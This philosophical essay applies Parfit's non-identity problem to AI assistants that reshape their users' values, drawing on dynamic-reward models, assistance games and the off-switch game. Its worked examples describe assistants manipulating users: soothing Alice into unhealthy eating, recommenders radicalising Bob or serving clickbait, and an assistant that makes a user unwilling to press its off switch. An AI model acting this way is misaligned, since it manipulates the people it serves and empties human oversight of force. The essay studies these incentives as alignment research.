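# The non-identity problem for AI systems that shape who their users become

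## The non-identity problem and the user who changes

The non-identity problem, a puzzle in population ethics, is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that leaves no one worse off because it also determines who will exist. Philosophers usually discuss it in connection with having children and using up resources that later generations will need. A similar choice can arise within a single life. An AI assistant that advises someone for years may affect what she values, whom she lives with and how she spends her days. When she later judges that advice, she uses values it helped to form. If she is content, it is hard to say who has a complaint.

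### Depletion

Derek Parfit (1984) set out the problem in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, using a case he called Depletion. A community must choose between using up certain resources and conserving them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better over the next two centuries than they would have under Conservation. For many centuries after that, people will live much worse because they will have to find substitutes for the lost resources. Most people feel that there is some moral reason against Depletion, but Parfit argued that the obvious explanation for this feeling, that the policy harms those who come later, is false.

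Parfit's argument starts from a fact about reproduction. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell, and if our parents had conceived a month earlier or later, a different child would have grown from different cells. Parfit claimed only that this is what would in fact have happened, not that it is a deep truth about what makes someone the person they are, so people with rival theories of identity could all accept it. A large economic policy changes the details of everyone's life, including whom people marry and when they conceive. Each year a larger share of the population therefore owes its existence to the policy, and after a century or two everyone does. Parfit asked how many of his readers would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

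The rest follows in a few steps:

1. The people living under Depletion several centuries from now would never have existed under Conservation.
2. Their lives are much poorer than the lives other people would have had, but they are worth living.
3. A life worth living is not worse, for the person who lives it, than never having existed.
4. So Depletion is worse for none of these people. Nor is it worse for the community that chooses it, which gains a little.
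5. An act can be bad only if it is bad for someone.
6. So there is nothing bad about choosing Depletion.

Step 3 holds whether or not bringing a person into existence can benefit them, because the policy either benefits the later people or leaves them neither better nor worse off. The philosopher David Velleman's essay *Persons in Prospect* describes people of the twenty-second century who are short of resources, walk to work and read by candlelight. They have to admit that we could not have saved anything for *them*, since our saving would have prevented their birth.

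The case threatens step 5, the person-affecting principle, which is appealing because wrongdoing seems to need a victim. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the principle gives only a necessary condition for wrongness. An act that is bad for nobody cannot be wrong, but an act that harms someone need not be wrong either. Parfit's last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), separates two versions of the principle. The first holds that an outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one, and the second that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. Someone can accept one version and reject the other. David Boonin, for example, thinks that choices like Depletion make things go much worse but are not wrong.

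Parfit rejected both versions, and thought the objection to Depletion was just as strong as if the same people had lived under either policy. He first replaced the principle with an impersonal standard, which compares how well people live, whoever they turn out to be. He had expected most readers to agree that the absence of a victim makes no moral difference, but by 2017 he acknowledged that they did not. Some still held the person-affecting principle. Many others took a middle view, on which we have reasons to avoid bad effects that are worse for nobody, but weaker reasons than if the effects had been worse for somebody.

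One reply to Parfit appeals to rights instead of harms. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so she has not made this one worse off, but she may still have violated its right to a good start. Parfit recalled a middle-aged man, born when his mother was fourteen, who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man said that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living, and that it was outrageous to suggest it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit observed that such a man can waive the right, but still believed it would have been better if the mother had waited. He thought the son's gladness was reasonable and the politician was also right, so the son's being glad afterwards did not settle whether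 the choice had been a good one.

### From different people to different selves

Adults also change, sometimes so much that their friends say they have become someone else. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person's core values and the person cannot fully know it before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* treats the change in values and the change in knowledge as separate. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches you what it is like and probably does nothing more. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, also changes what you care about. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) opens with an example in which Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and at midnight you must decide once and for all. His minions, who plainly enjoy their dark lives, tell you that the choice is easy, but they are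 already vampires and their recommendation reflects a vampire's tastes.

The definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025), an introduction for students, notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. It also raises the question of whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience, or to try to prevent one. Paul mostly asked how a person can rationally choose such an experience for herself, whereas an assistant can cause or prevent one in someone else.

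Parents are often in that position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the parallel with Parfit when discussing them. Some parents of deaf children have to decide whether the child should receive a cochlear implant, ideally before the age of three, when the child is too young to have a say. With the implant the child grows up in a hearing community, and without it in a deaf one, and each offers goods that the other cannot. The two upbringings would produce radically different people. On this reasoning, whichever person develops has no grounds for complaint, because wishing that the parents had chosen otherwise would be like wishing not to exist. The encyclopedia adds a fallback argument for readers who doubt that an implant affects who exists. The two lives are so different that a person who has lived one cannot tell what the other would have been worth to them, and so cannot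 claim that it would have been better, which still makes it hard to say how the choice did harm.

Applying the non-identity problem to an assistant and its user requires three terms. A *self*, here, is a person during a stretch of life with fairly settled values, so one human being can be several selves in turn. The *present self* is the user with the values held before the assistant's influence. A *resulting self* is the user with the values held after a given course of action by the assistant. Suppose that an assistant could take any of several courses with the same user. Each leads to a different resulting self, and each of these may be glad to be who it is. Whichever course the assistant takes, the resulting self has no complaint, and the selves that might have complained never exist. If an act can be bad only when it is bad for someone, and we judge this by asking the resulting self,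 the assistant seems unable to do wrong.

The parallel is limited because different human beings are born in Parfit's case, whereas the user remains the same human being throughout, with the same body and past. Philosophers dispute whether a change of values produces a different self in a sense strong enough to support the argument. Even if it does, the cases differ because nobody alive when the community chooses Depletion loses by it, whereas the user's present self exists before the assistant acts, has a view about what it would like to become, and may dread the outcome that the resulting self will welcome.

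Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about her diet. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. By then she endorses everything the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it at the start.

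The assistant would be easier to judge if Alice had only learned a fact, such as that her old diet was doing her no harm. A *preference change* here means a change in what a person wants or values for its own sake, not in what she knows about how to get it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, shows why this distinction matters. One common proposal is that an AI system should serve the user's informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew enough. This works when her preferences are stable and she is still finding out what they are, but it doesn't specify how the system should help someone whose informed preferences themselves change.

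*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) lists as a dilemma whether AI companions should cater to what users want now or challenge it for the sake of their long-term good. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) contrasts preserving a user's existing preferences with encouraging legitimate change in them, but adds that it is unclear what, if anything, would make a change legitimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on Paul to argue that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may block experiences that would have helped them grow.

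### Mara and her assistant

An invented case lets us compare different answers to the problem. Mara lives in the town where she grew up and talks to an AI assistant most days. The assistant can do one of three things. It can leave her alone, in which case she stays where she is. It can encourage her to move abroad, in which case she goes. Or it can draw her into relying on it for company and for decisions large and small, until most of her life is arranged around it.

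Each of the three courses leaves Mara with somewhat different values. The four selves to consult are therefore Mara as she is now and Mara as she would be after each course. Each self rates all three lives on the same scale from 0 to 10, according to how good one period of that life is by that self's standards.

| Whose ratings | Stay | Move | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 6 | 5 | 2 |
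| Self after staying | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Self after moving | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Self after relying | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Each row shows how one self rates the three lives, and each column shows how the four selves rate one life. Every resulting self ranks its own life first, just as the man who wrote to *The Times* was glad of his. The Mara who moved gives her life abroad a 9 and can hardly imagine having stayed. The Mara who relied on the assistant gives her own life a 10, the highest number in the table, although every other self ranks that life last.

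Staying also changes Mara, though less. She now rates the move at 5 and home at 6, but after some years in the town she rates the move at only 3. So Mara changes even if the assistant does nothing. The *inaction baseline* is how her life and values would have developed without the assistant's help. In this example, it is the life she leads if she stays, together with the self that staying produces.

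Parfit's steps apply to the three resulting selves. The assistant's choice determines which of them comes about, each rates its own life well, and none would have preferred another. In one respect their position is stronger than that of the people in Depletion, who could only say that never existing would have been no better for them. Each of Mara's resulting selves can say that, by its own standards, the alternatives would have been worse. The steps fit the present self badly, because it gives the relying life a 2 and can say so before anything has happened.

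The table makes two assumptions that philosophers contest. First, it puts all four selves on the same scale, so that a 10 from one means more than a 9 from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether such comparisons succeed is an open question. Second, it lets each self score lives it has not led, which Paul says we cannot do when the experience is transformative. We will not have such a table for real users, but the assumptions are deliberately generous. Carroll and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a person's evaluations and how those evaluations change are known. They argue that if the difficulty persists under full knowledge, it cannot be due to ignorance of what people want.

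### A model in which the standard of judgement changes

Engineers usually use a Markov decision process to model an AI system that acts over time. The model consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward on average. The single reward function never changes, so the model can't represent a user who comes to judge things differently.

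Carroll and colleagues add that room. Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP, for Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process) is a formal model of sequential decisions in which the user's standard of evaluation can change and the AI's actions can change it. In their notation it is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of value parameters. Each $\theta$ stands for one possible condition of the user's mind. Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ broadly, as anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods, but in Mara's case we can think of it as her values. The transition rule $T$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next $\theta$, so one action can change both. When the assistant persuades Mara to emigrate,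 it changes the country she lives in and, in time, what she wants from life. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the four rows of Mara's table are simple examples of these functions.

The choice would be easy if one policy were best under every reward function the user could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. Mara's case is ambiguous because her present self and her self after staying both favour leaving her alone, while her self after moving favours the move and her self after relying favours reliance.

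Adding $\theta$ to the ordinary model's state does not make the new model unnecessary. The ordinary model allows anything relevant to go into the state, so with $\theta$ included, one reward function could take the user's values into account. The enlarged state would correctly record which values the user holds at the time, but the designer would still have to decide whether to score the period by them. Suppose the state is "Mara relies on the assistant and has the values that come with relying on it". A period in that state would get a reward of 10 by the values she has then, 2 by the values she has now, and 1 by the values she would have had abroad.

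Carroll and colleagues argue that using the values she holds at that moment is already a moral position, and only one of eight that they compare. It also ignores the views most of us have now about futures in which we would feel differently. Someone who is not being manipulated may object strongly to a future in which she is manipulated and happy. Under the alternative reading of the enlarged state, adding $\theta$ does not settle which values to use for scoring.

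They also prove that once a designer has decided how to score a whole course of events, including any changes of values along the way, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function. In the rewritten problem, the state contains the entire history so far, and the only reward comes at the final step and equals the score of the whole history. Every policy does exactly as well in the new problem as in the old. This result doesn't settle whose evaluation counts, because the designer already decides that by choosing the score.

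A user's ratings before and after a change are also not enough to determine which self's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whose recommender system can make him believe conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He rates being shown them at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. They also describe Diana, who is tired and whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards of the two cases match exactly. Many people would nonetheless side with Bob as he was before and with Diana as she is afterwards, and no general rule based only on the mathematics can give both verdicts.

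## Deferring to the user as they are now

One view is that an assistant should follow the preferences of the user as they are now. Only Mara's present self can instruct the assistant, agree to a plan or refuse one. Her resulting selves don't exist yet, and at most one of them ever will. *Deference* means acting on the user's wishes and accepting the user's correction, and only the present self has wishes when the assistant has to act.

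We already defer to competent adults in this way. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) considers two reasons for doing so. The first is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. Dworkin thought this could not fully explain the practice, because we also let people act against what they take to be their interests. We let smokers smoke even when they would prefer to quit, and we let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it. He preferred the second reason, that autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping a life according to our own values. An assistant that steers Mara abroad because the resulting Mara will be pleased takes that responsibility away from her.

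Another argument for deferring to the user's current values is that an assistant that ignores future values seems to have no incentive to change them. If the developers of Alice's assistant had scored it by the values she held at the start, her later contentment would not have raised its score. Current practice is close to this. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer.

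But if the user changes, an assistant that defers to her as she is "now" must either keep deferring to the self that first instructed it or defer to each new self in turn.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

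Most of us think that someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, as long as the recipient's judgement is sound. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, the friend can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgement, as temptation clouded Odysseus's when he was tied to the mast. Parfit stipulated that the wife does not think her husband's judgement is clouded. He argued that she can still refuse her husband if she regards the young man she married as an earlier self whom her cynical husband has replaced. On that view, her husband cannot release her because she made the promise to someone else. Parfit claimed only that his view of personal identity makes this way of thinking more plausible, and denied that the view entails it.

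An assistant could easily end up in the wife's position. A user might tell it at twenty-five to give a tenth of her income to charity every month, whatever she says later, and then at forty tell it to stop.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) replied that Parfit had applied only half of his own principle. If the two selves are so separate that the older man cannot release his wife from her promise, then the young man cannot sign away land that the older man will inherit. The same objection applies to the charitable user, since it is the woman of forty who earns the money. Beck added that the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he perhaps keeps some of his right to release his wife. Twenty years have probably changed the wife too, and on Parfit's reasoning her younger self's promise may no longer bind her.

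### Earlier wishes and dementia

Families and doctors face a similar choice when dementia changes what a patient wants. Dworkin argued that a competent person's decisions about her later care keep their authority after she loses the capacity to direct her life, even if she then asks for something else. He called this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he should ask for one in a moment of weakness. When he needs blood, he pleads for it. Dworkin thought that we should give it to him, because he is competent to run his own life and has changed his mind. If the man were deranged when he demanded the transfusion, Dworkin thought that giving it would violate his autonomy, at least if he would recover and be appalled. The difference is whether the man still had the capacity to revise his decision when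 he asked. Expected regret does not explain it, since Dworkin would also give blood to a competent man who was sure to regret it the next day.

Dworkin admitted that the argument has "austere consequences". It implies that respect for autonomy requires us to refuse life-prolonging care to a patient with dementia who begs for it, if she ruled it out years before. He said we may have other reasons to provide the care, but we would then be overriding her autonomy. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, recounts Dworkin's best-known case, Margo, a sociable middle-aged woman with advancing dementia who plainly enjoys her life. Dworkin held that if she had signed a directive refusing treatment, following it would be in her best interests.

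The law professor Rebecca Dresser rejects this in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). People cannot be sure how they will fare with dementia, and patients often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value. Research on affective forecasting (predicting one's own future feelings) has found that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Many patients have also forgotten the values behind their directives and now have other concerns. Dresser would limit the power of directives and have doctors and families examine how each option would affect the patient as she is now.

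Her point about forecasting also matters for assistants. In Mara's table, the present self gives the move a 5 and the self after moving gives it a 9, and by assumption the gap comes from a difference in values. With a real user, a mistaken forecast could produce the same gap, and an assistant that simply deferred to the user's present score would act on the mistake.

Dworkin's principle of precedent autonomy protects a person's earlier wishes only if she did not change her mind while still competent, and most people who use assistants remain competent. If Mara comes to rely on her assistant and is still competent, both Dworkin's rule and Dresser's favour her new wishes.

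In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) proposes a test that applies to each of a person's former values separately. A former value still bears on her good if she can no longer understand what she valued and why. If she still understands it but has dropped it, she has revised it, and it no longer counts. One of his examples is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once cared about keeping in the family. On this view, her old wish may still matter even though she has other values now. If Mara comes to rely on her assistant, she can probably still explain why she used to want friends and decisions of her own. If so, she has revised those values, and they no longer count under the test, even though the assistant caused the revision.

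### Why an uncertain assistant accepts correction

Computer scientists have modeled deference mathematically. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a standard assistance game, in which one human and one robot share a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Only the human knows the function, so the robot has to learn it from what she does.

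Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to study when an AI system would let someone turn it off. Their robot has a plan whose value to the human is $U$, a number the robot does not know. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait, and the human then either allows it, for $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows a plan of value $U$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

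$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 4 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 60% of 4, or 2.4, on average, which is 2 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot accepts correction because the human's decision to stop it is evidence that the plan was bad for the human.

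The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the robot is certain of $U$ and the human sometimes chooses wrongly, it does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also worked out the case in which the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

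$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rate at which the human's approval rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is useful when the robot is unsure and her approval reliably reflects her interests, and less useful when the robot is confident in a guess that she is likely to overrule. Designers cannot just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what its user wants cannot choose anything useful to propose.

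*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on making AI systems accept changes to their goals, points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already aims at the human's utility, and that building such a system is an open problem. Solving it would still leave the problem that users change.

### When the assistant can move the objective

In the off-switch game, $U$ is fixed before the robot's first move and never changes. An assistant that spends years with someone also acts before it asks. Suppose Mara's assistant aims at the rating she will give her life once she is living it. If it proposes the move or the reliance today, she refuses both and it gets a rating of 6. If it first draws her into relying on it and then asks whether to carry on, she rates carrying on at 10 and stopping at 4, so she agrees. The assistant never disables the off switch and would stop if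 she told it to, but it has helped choose which version of her it defers to.

Uncertainty about what Mara wants today does not remove this incentive, because the assistant may still be fairly confident about what she will want after a year of using it. A working off switch does not remove it either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a functional off switch as one where, if the agent waits and the human replies "off", the agent ends up off. That condition can hold even if the assistant has made the user unwilling to press the switch.

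Recent work on assistance games allows preferences to change, within limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many rounds in which the human may have a different preference in each. The assistant sees her actions but not her preferences. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players, with which their average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

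These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so a user's preferences can change over time but the assistant cannot influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance once preferences can depend on earlier rounds. They model this dependence as an adversary who chooses preferences to make the task hard, and real users are presumably easier to help. Even so, the benchmark compares strategies on one given sequence of preferences, so it does not account for the possibility that another strategy could have led the user to want something else.

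In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that designers should govern how a user's preferences develop and limit how an AI system influences that development. This requires a standard for telling good influence from bad, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Holding to the first values

A designer could instead block the route through the later self by fixing the user's values at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. In the notation of the dynamic-reward model, the assistant chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

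$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

The sum runs over all $H$ steps, and the subscript $\theta_0$ means that the assistant judges every step by the values the user had at step 0, even long after she has stopped holding them. One way to build such a system is to learn a model of what the user wants and then train the assistant to maximise that model's score over long conversations.

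The objective can lead to *lock-in*, which means holding a user to earlier values although they have changed or would have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, although he would have come to question them. They also imagine Bob, whose recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If the designer records Bob's values before the change, the system does not try to change them, but if the designer records them afterwards, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and would try to convert him again if he returned to his former outlook. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist he will probably ask to remain one.

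Carroll and colleagues also show that an assistant serving a user's initial values may have to change those values. They adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue this on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each period of that life −10. These ratings don't count under the initial-reward objective, which uses only what he wanted at the start, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one.

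Derek's case refutes the argument that an assistant has no reason to alter values it ignores. An objective has an *influence incentive* when every best policy under it changes the user's values from what they would have been without the assistant. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. Every policy that best serves that ambition also makes him lose it. The assistant gains nothing from the change, but it has no reason to avoid causing it. Carroll and colleagues note that the resulting unhappiness can be arbitrarily large.

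### Serving each moment in turn

The alternative is to follow the user as she changes, but stop the assistant from planning for the change. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the myopic objective, the assistant chooses each action to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

At each step $t$, the assistant uses the user's current values and looks no further ahead. This avoids lock-in, because the assistant follows when the user changes her mind. It also rules out some manipulation, because a system trained to look one step ahead cannot learn to plan a way of changing someone that takes ten steps.

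Clickbait is the counterexample. A sensational headline gets more immediate engagement than a good article, so a myopic recommender shows it. The user gradually becomes disillusioned and gets less from every later recommendation, but the recommender keeps choosing clickbait at each step. It changes her attitude without planning to, and because it does not look ahead, it never takes the damage into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that looks further ahead and counts later ratings can do better by changing the user so that those ratings rise. Any rule for weighting several selves has this difficulty.

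Fixed and moving deference give opposite answers in a second version of Alice's case, also from Carroll and colleagues. Here she asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant refuses under the initial-reward objective and places the order under the myopic objective.

Parfit's distinction helps here. If Alice is hungry and tired when she asks, her case resembles that of the smoker who begs for a cigarette. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it becomes immediate. They also distinguish immediate wants from longer-term commitments and values. A person can have all of these at once, so Alice's present self on the evening of the order may include both the craving and the wish to resist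 it. But if she makes the same request calmly the next morning, and explains that she has decided to enjoy her food and accept the risk, she resembles the middle-aged Russian. Most people would then say that she can cancel her own instruction.

An assistant that sees only the two requests may be unable to tell which situation it is in. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with people whose moral choices shifted from one session to another. Some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. Their later choices are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier choices are better if they had stopped considering all the information. The paper concludes that an AI system's designers need to understand why the choices changed before deciding which to follow.

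### Mara under deference

Under this rule the assistant leaves Mara alone, because her present self prefers to stay. The initial-reward objective gives this answer for every period. The myopic objective does too when applied to the same three options, and after some years at home her new self still puts staying first. The assistant doesn't draw her into a dependence that she would now dread. But she also never finds out that she could have had a life abroad that she would have rated at 9. The assistant forgoes that life on behalf of a present self who preferred home by only one point.

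The myopic result is less secure than it looks, because a real assistant usually makes small choices, such as whether to keep tonight's conversation going for another half hour, rather than choosing between whole lives. Mara may be glad of the extra time every evening, and after two years she may have the values of the self that relies on the assistant, although she would have refused that life if offered it at the start.

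Suppose that a designer installs the rule only at that point. Mara now puts relying first, and under both objectives the assistant should continue. The designer might try to use the values she held before the assistant influenced them. But her one-point preference for staying may have come from an earlier app that filled her evenings with news of her home town, and her parents and school influenced her before that. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form preferences through the choices they make, the tools they use and even the wording of the questions others ask them, so there may be no uninfluenced Mara to return to. To choose one starting date over another, the designer would have to judge how she came by her values, and deferring to her present self doesn't help with that. Only the present Mara, who relies on her assistant, can instruct it, consent or refuse, and she wants it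 to stay.

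## Letting the person the user becomes be the judge

A designer could instead let the person the user becomes be the judge. The assistant would then do whatever the user will approve of after living with the results. People often treat their friends this way, for instance when they push a friend to apply for a job and tell her she will thank them later.

### The case for hindsight

The present self has to judge lives she has not led, and some things can be known only from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of falling in love. A real Mara who rated life abroad at 5 would partly be guessing. After some years abroad, she would know what it was like. It would also be her own life by then, and if anyone is entitled to say whether a life is going well, it is presumably the person living it.

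The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) sets out and then rejects a further argument in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*. Suppose you know that tomorrow you will reasonably be 80% confident of something, and that you will be at least as well informed then as you are now. Some philosophers think you should be 80% confident today, because your future self is an authority you have no reason to doubt. The same might be true of desires, so that if you will reasonably prefer something later, when you are no worse at knowing or evaluating things, you should prefer it now.

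Hindsight clearly helps when the user was missing facts. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained one shopping adviser on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had seen how the purchase turned out. They tested both on 200 people, who had to find products that met a requirement such as 8K resolution. Right after the conversation, people rated the two advisers almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met the requirement, the first adviser's rating fell to 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

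However, the shoppers wanted the same thing throughout. The paper's formal model gives the customer one fixed set of preferences, and hindsight only reveals whether the purchase satisfied them. The experiment therefore supports asking the later self about facts, but it doesn't show whether to trust her when her values have changed too.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Public policy has its own version of the rule. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing options. A cafeteria manager who lists the salads first is nudging her customers toward them. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

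The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that a nudge is legitimate if the person, after being nudged, would be glad of it if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and reasoning power, and no irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether she is glad someone nudged her, not only whether she is glad of her choice, because some people would rather choose badly than let others steer them. Mara might love her life abroad and still be furious to learn that her assistant had arranged it.

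Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, argued that the test works when people already know what they want and need help getting it, or when they need help resisting temptation. It fails to pick out an answer when people would be content with either of two nudges, or when the nudge shapes what they later prefer. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes one of Sunstein's examples, in which a woman's default health plan is a cheap one called Bronze, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan called Gold, and she prefers that one.

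Larger decisions raise the same difficulty. In the law article *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test is indeterminate for transformative experiences, since people might be happy with whichever choice they made. They think directly comparing how well the person would fare under each choice might settle the matter, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

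Sometimes the test gives a definite answer that seems wrong. In Pettigrew's Happy Parent case, a man without children values his present life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts, he will bond with the child and value being a parent at 128 and his old life at 4. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting. Afterwards he is delighted, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has steered him towards something he did not want, knowing that this would make him want it. His later self clearly prefers being a parent, and asking him under ideal conditions would not change that, because those conditions remove ignorance and faulty reasoning, and his love for the child is neither.

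A test that allows the nudge only if the person approves both before and after is not enough, as Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent case shows. Another man values parenthood at 128 and his current life at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and the alternative at 8. He prefers parenthood both times, but adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew instead proposes weighing the values of all the person's selves.

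The later self also has an interest in the verdict. Pettigrew considers a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Once retired, she will be glad of every extra pound, because she collects the pension and the hardship of saving is over. If her approval then were enough, it would always be legitimate to nudge people into sacrifices for their old age, however large. Earlier selves bear some of the consequences, so the argument that the later self should judge because she bears them is incomplete.

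### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman's paper is about people who decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad they did. In one example, she could go to the cinema or work on a paper. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible here, but in other cases it can recommend choices that are plainly mistaken.

Pettigrew gives a version of one of her examples. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and will prefer having had it to having had any other, including the healthy child she would have had by waiting. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a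 bad reason to conceive now.

Deborah's case is also a non-identity case, because waiting would have produced a different child. If she conceives now and the child's life is worth living, the child has no complaint and she has no regrets. Everyone we could ask afterwards would approve of her choice, even though she should not have made it.

Harman thinks it is reasonable for the mother to love her child and be glad the child exists, even if she admits that things would have gone better had she waited. The mistake is to act on that later preference in advance, before there is any child to love. A better-informed future self can be an authority on what you should believe now, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. Desires are different, because what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love and what you have become, and these change.

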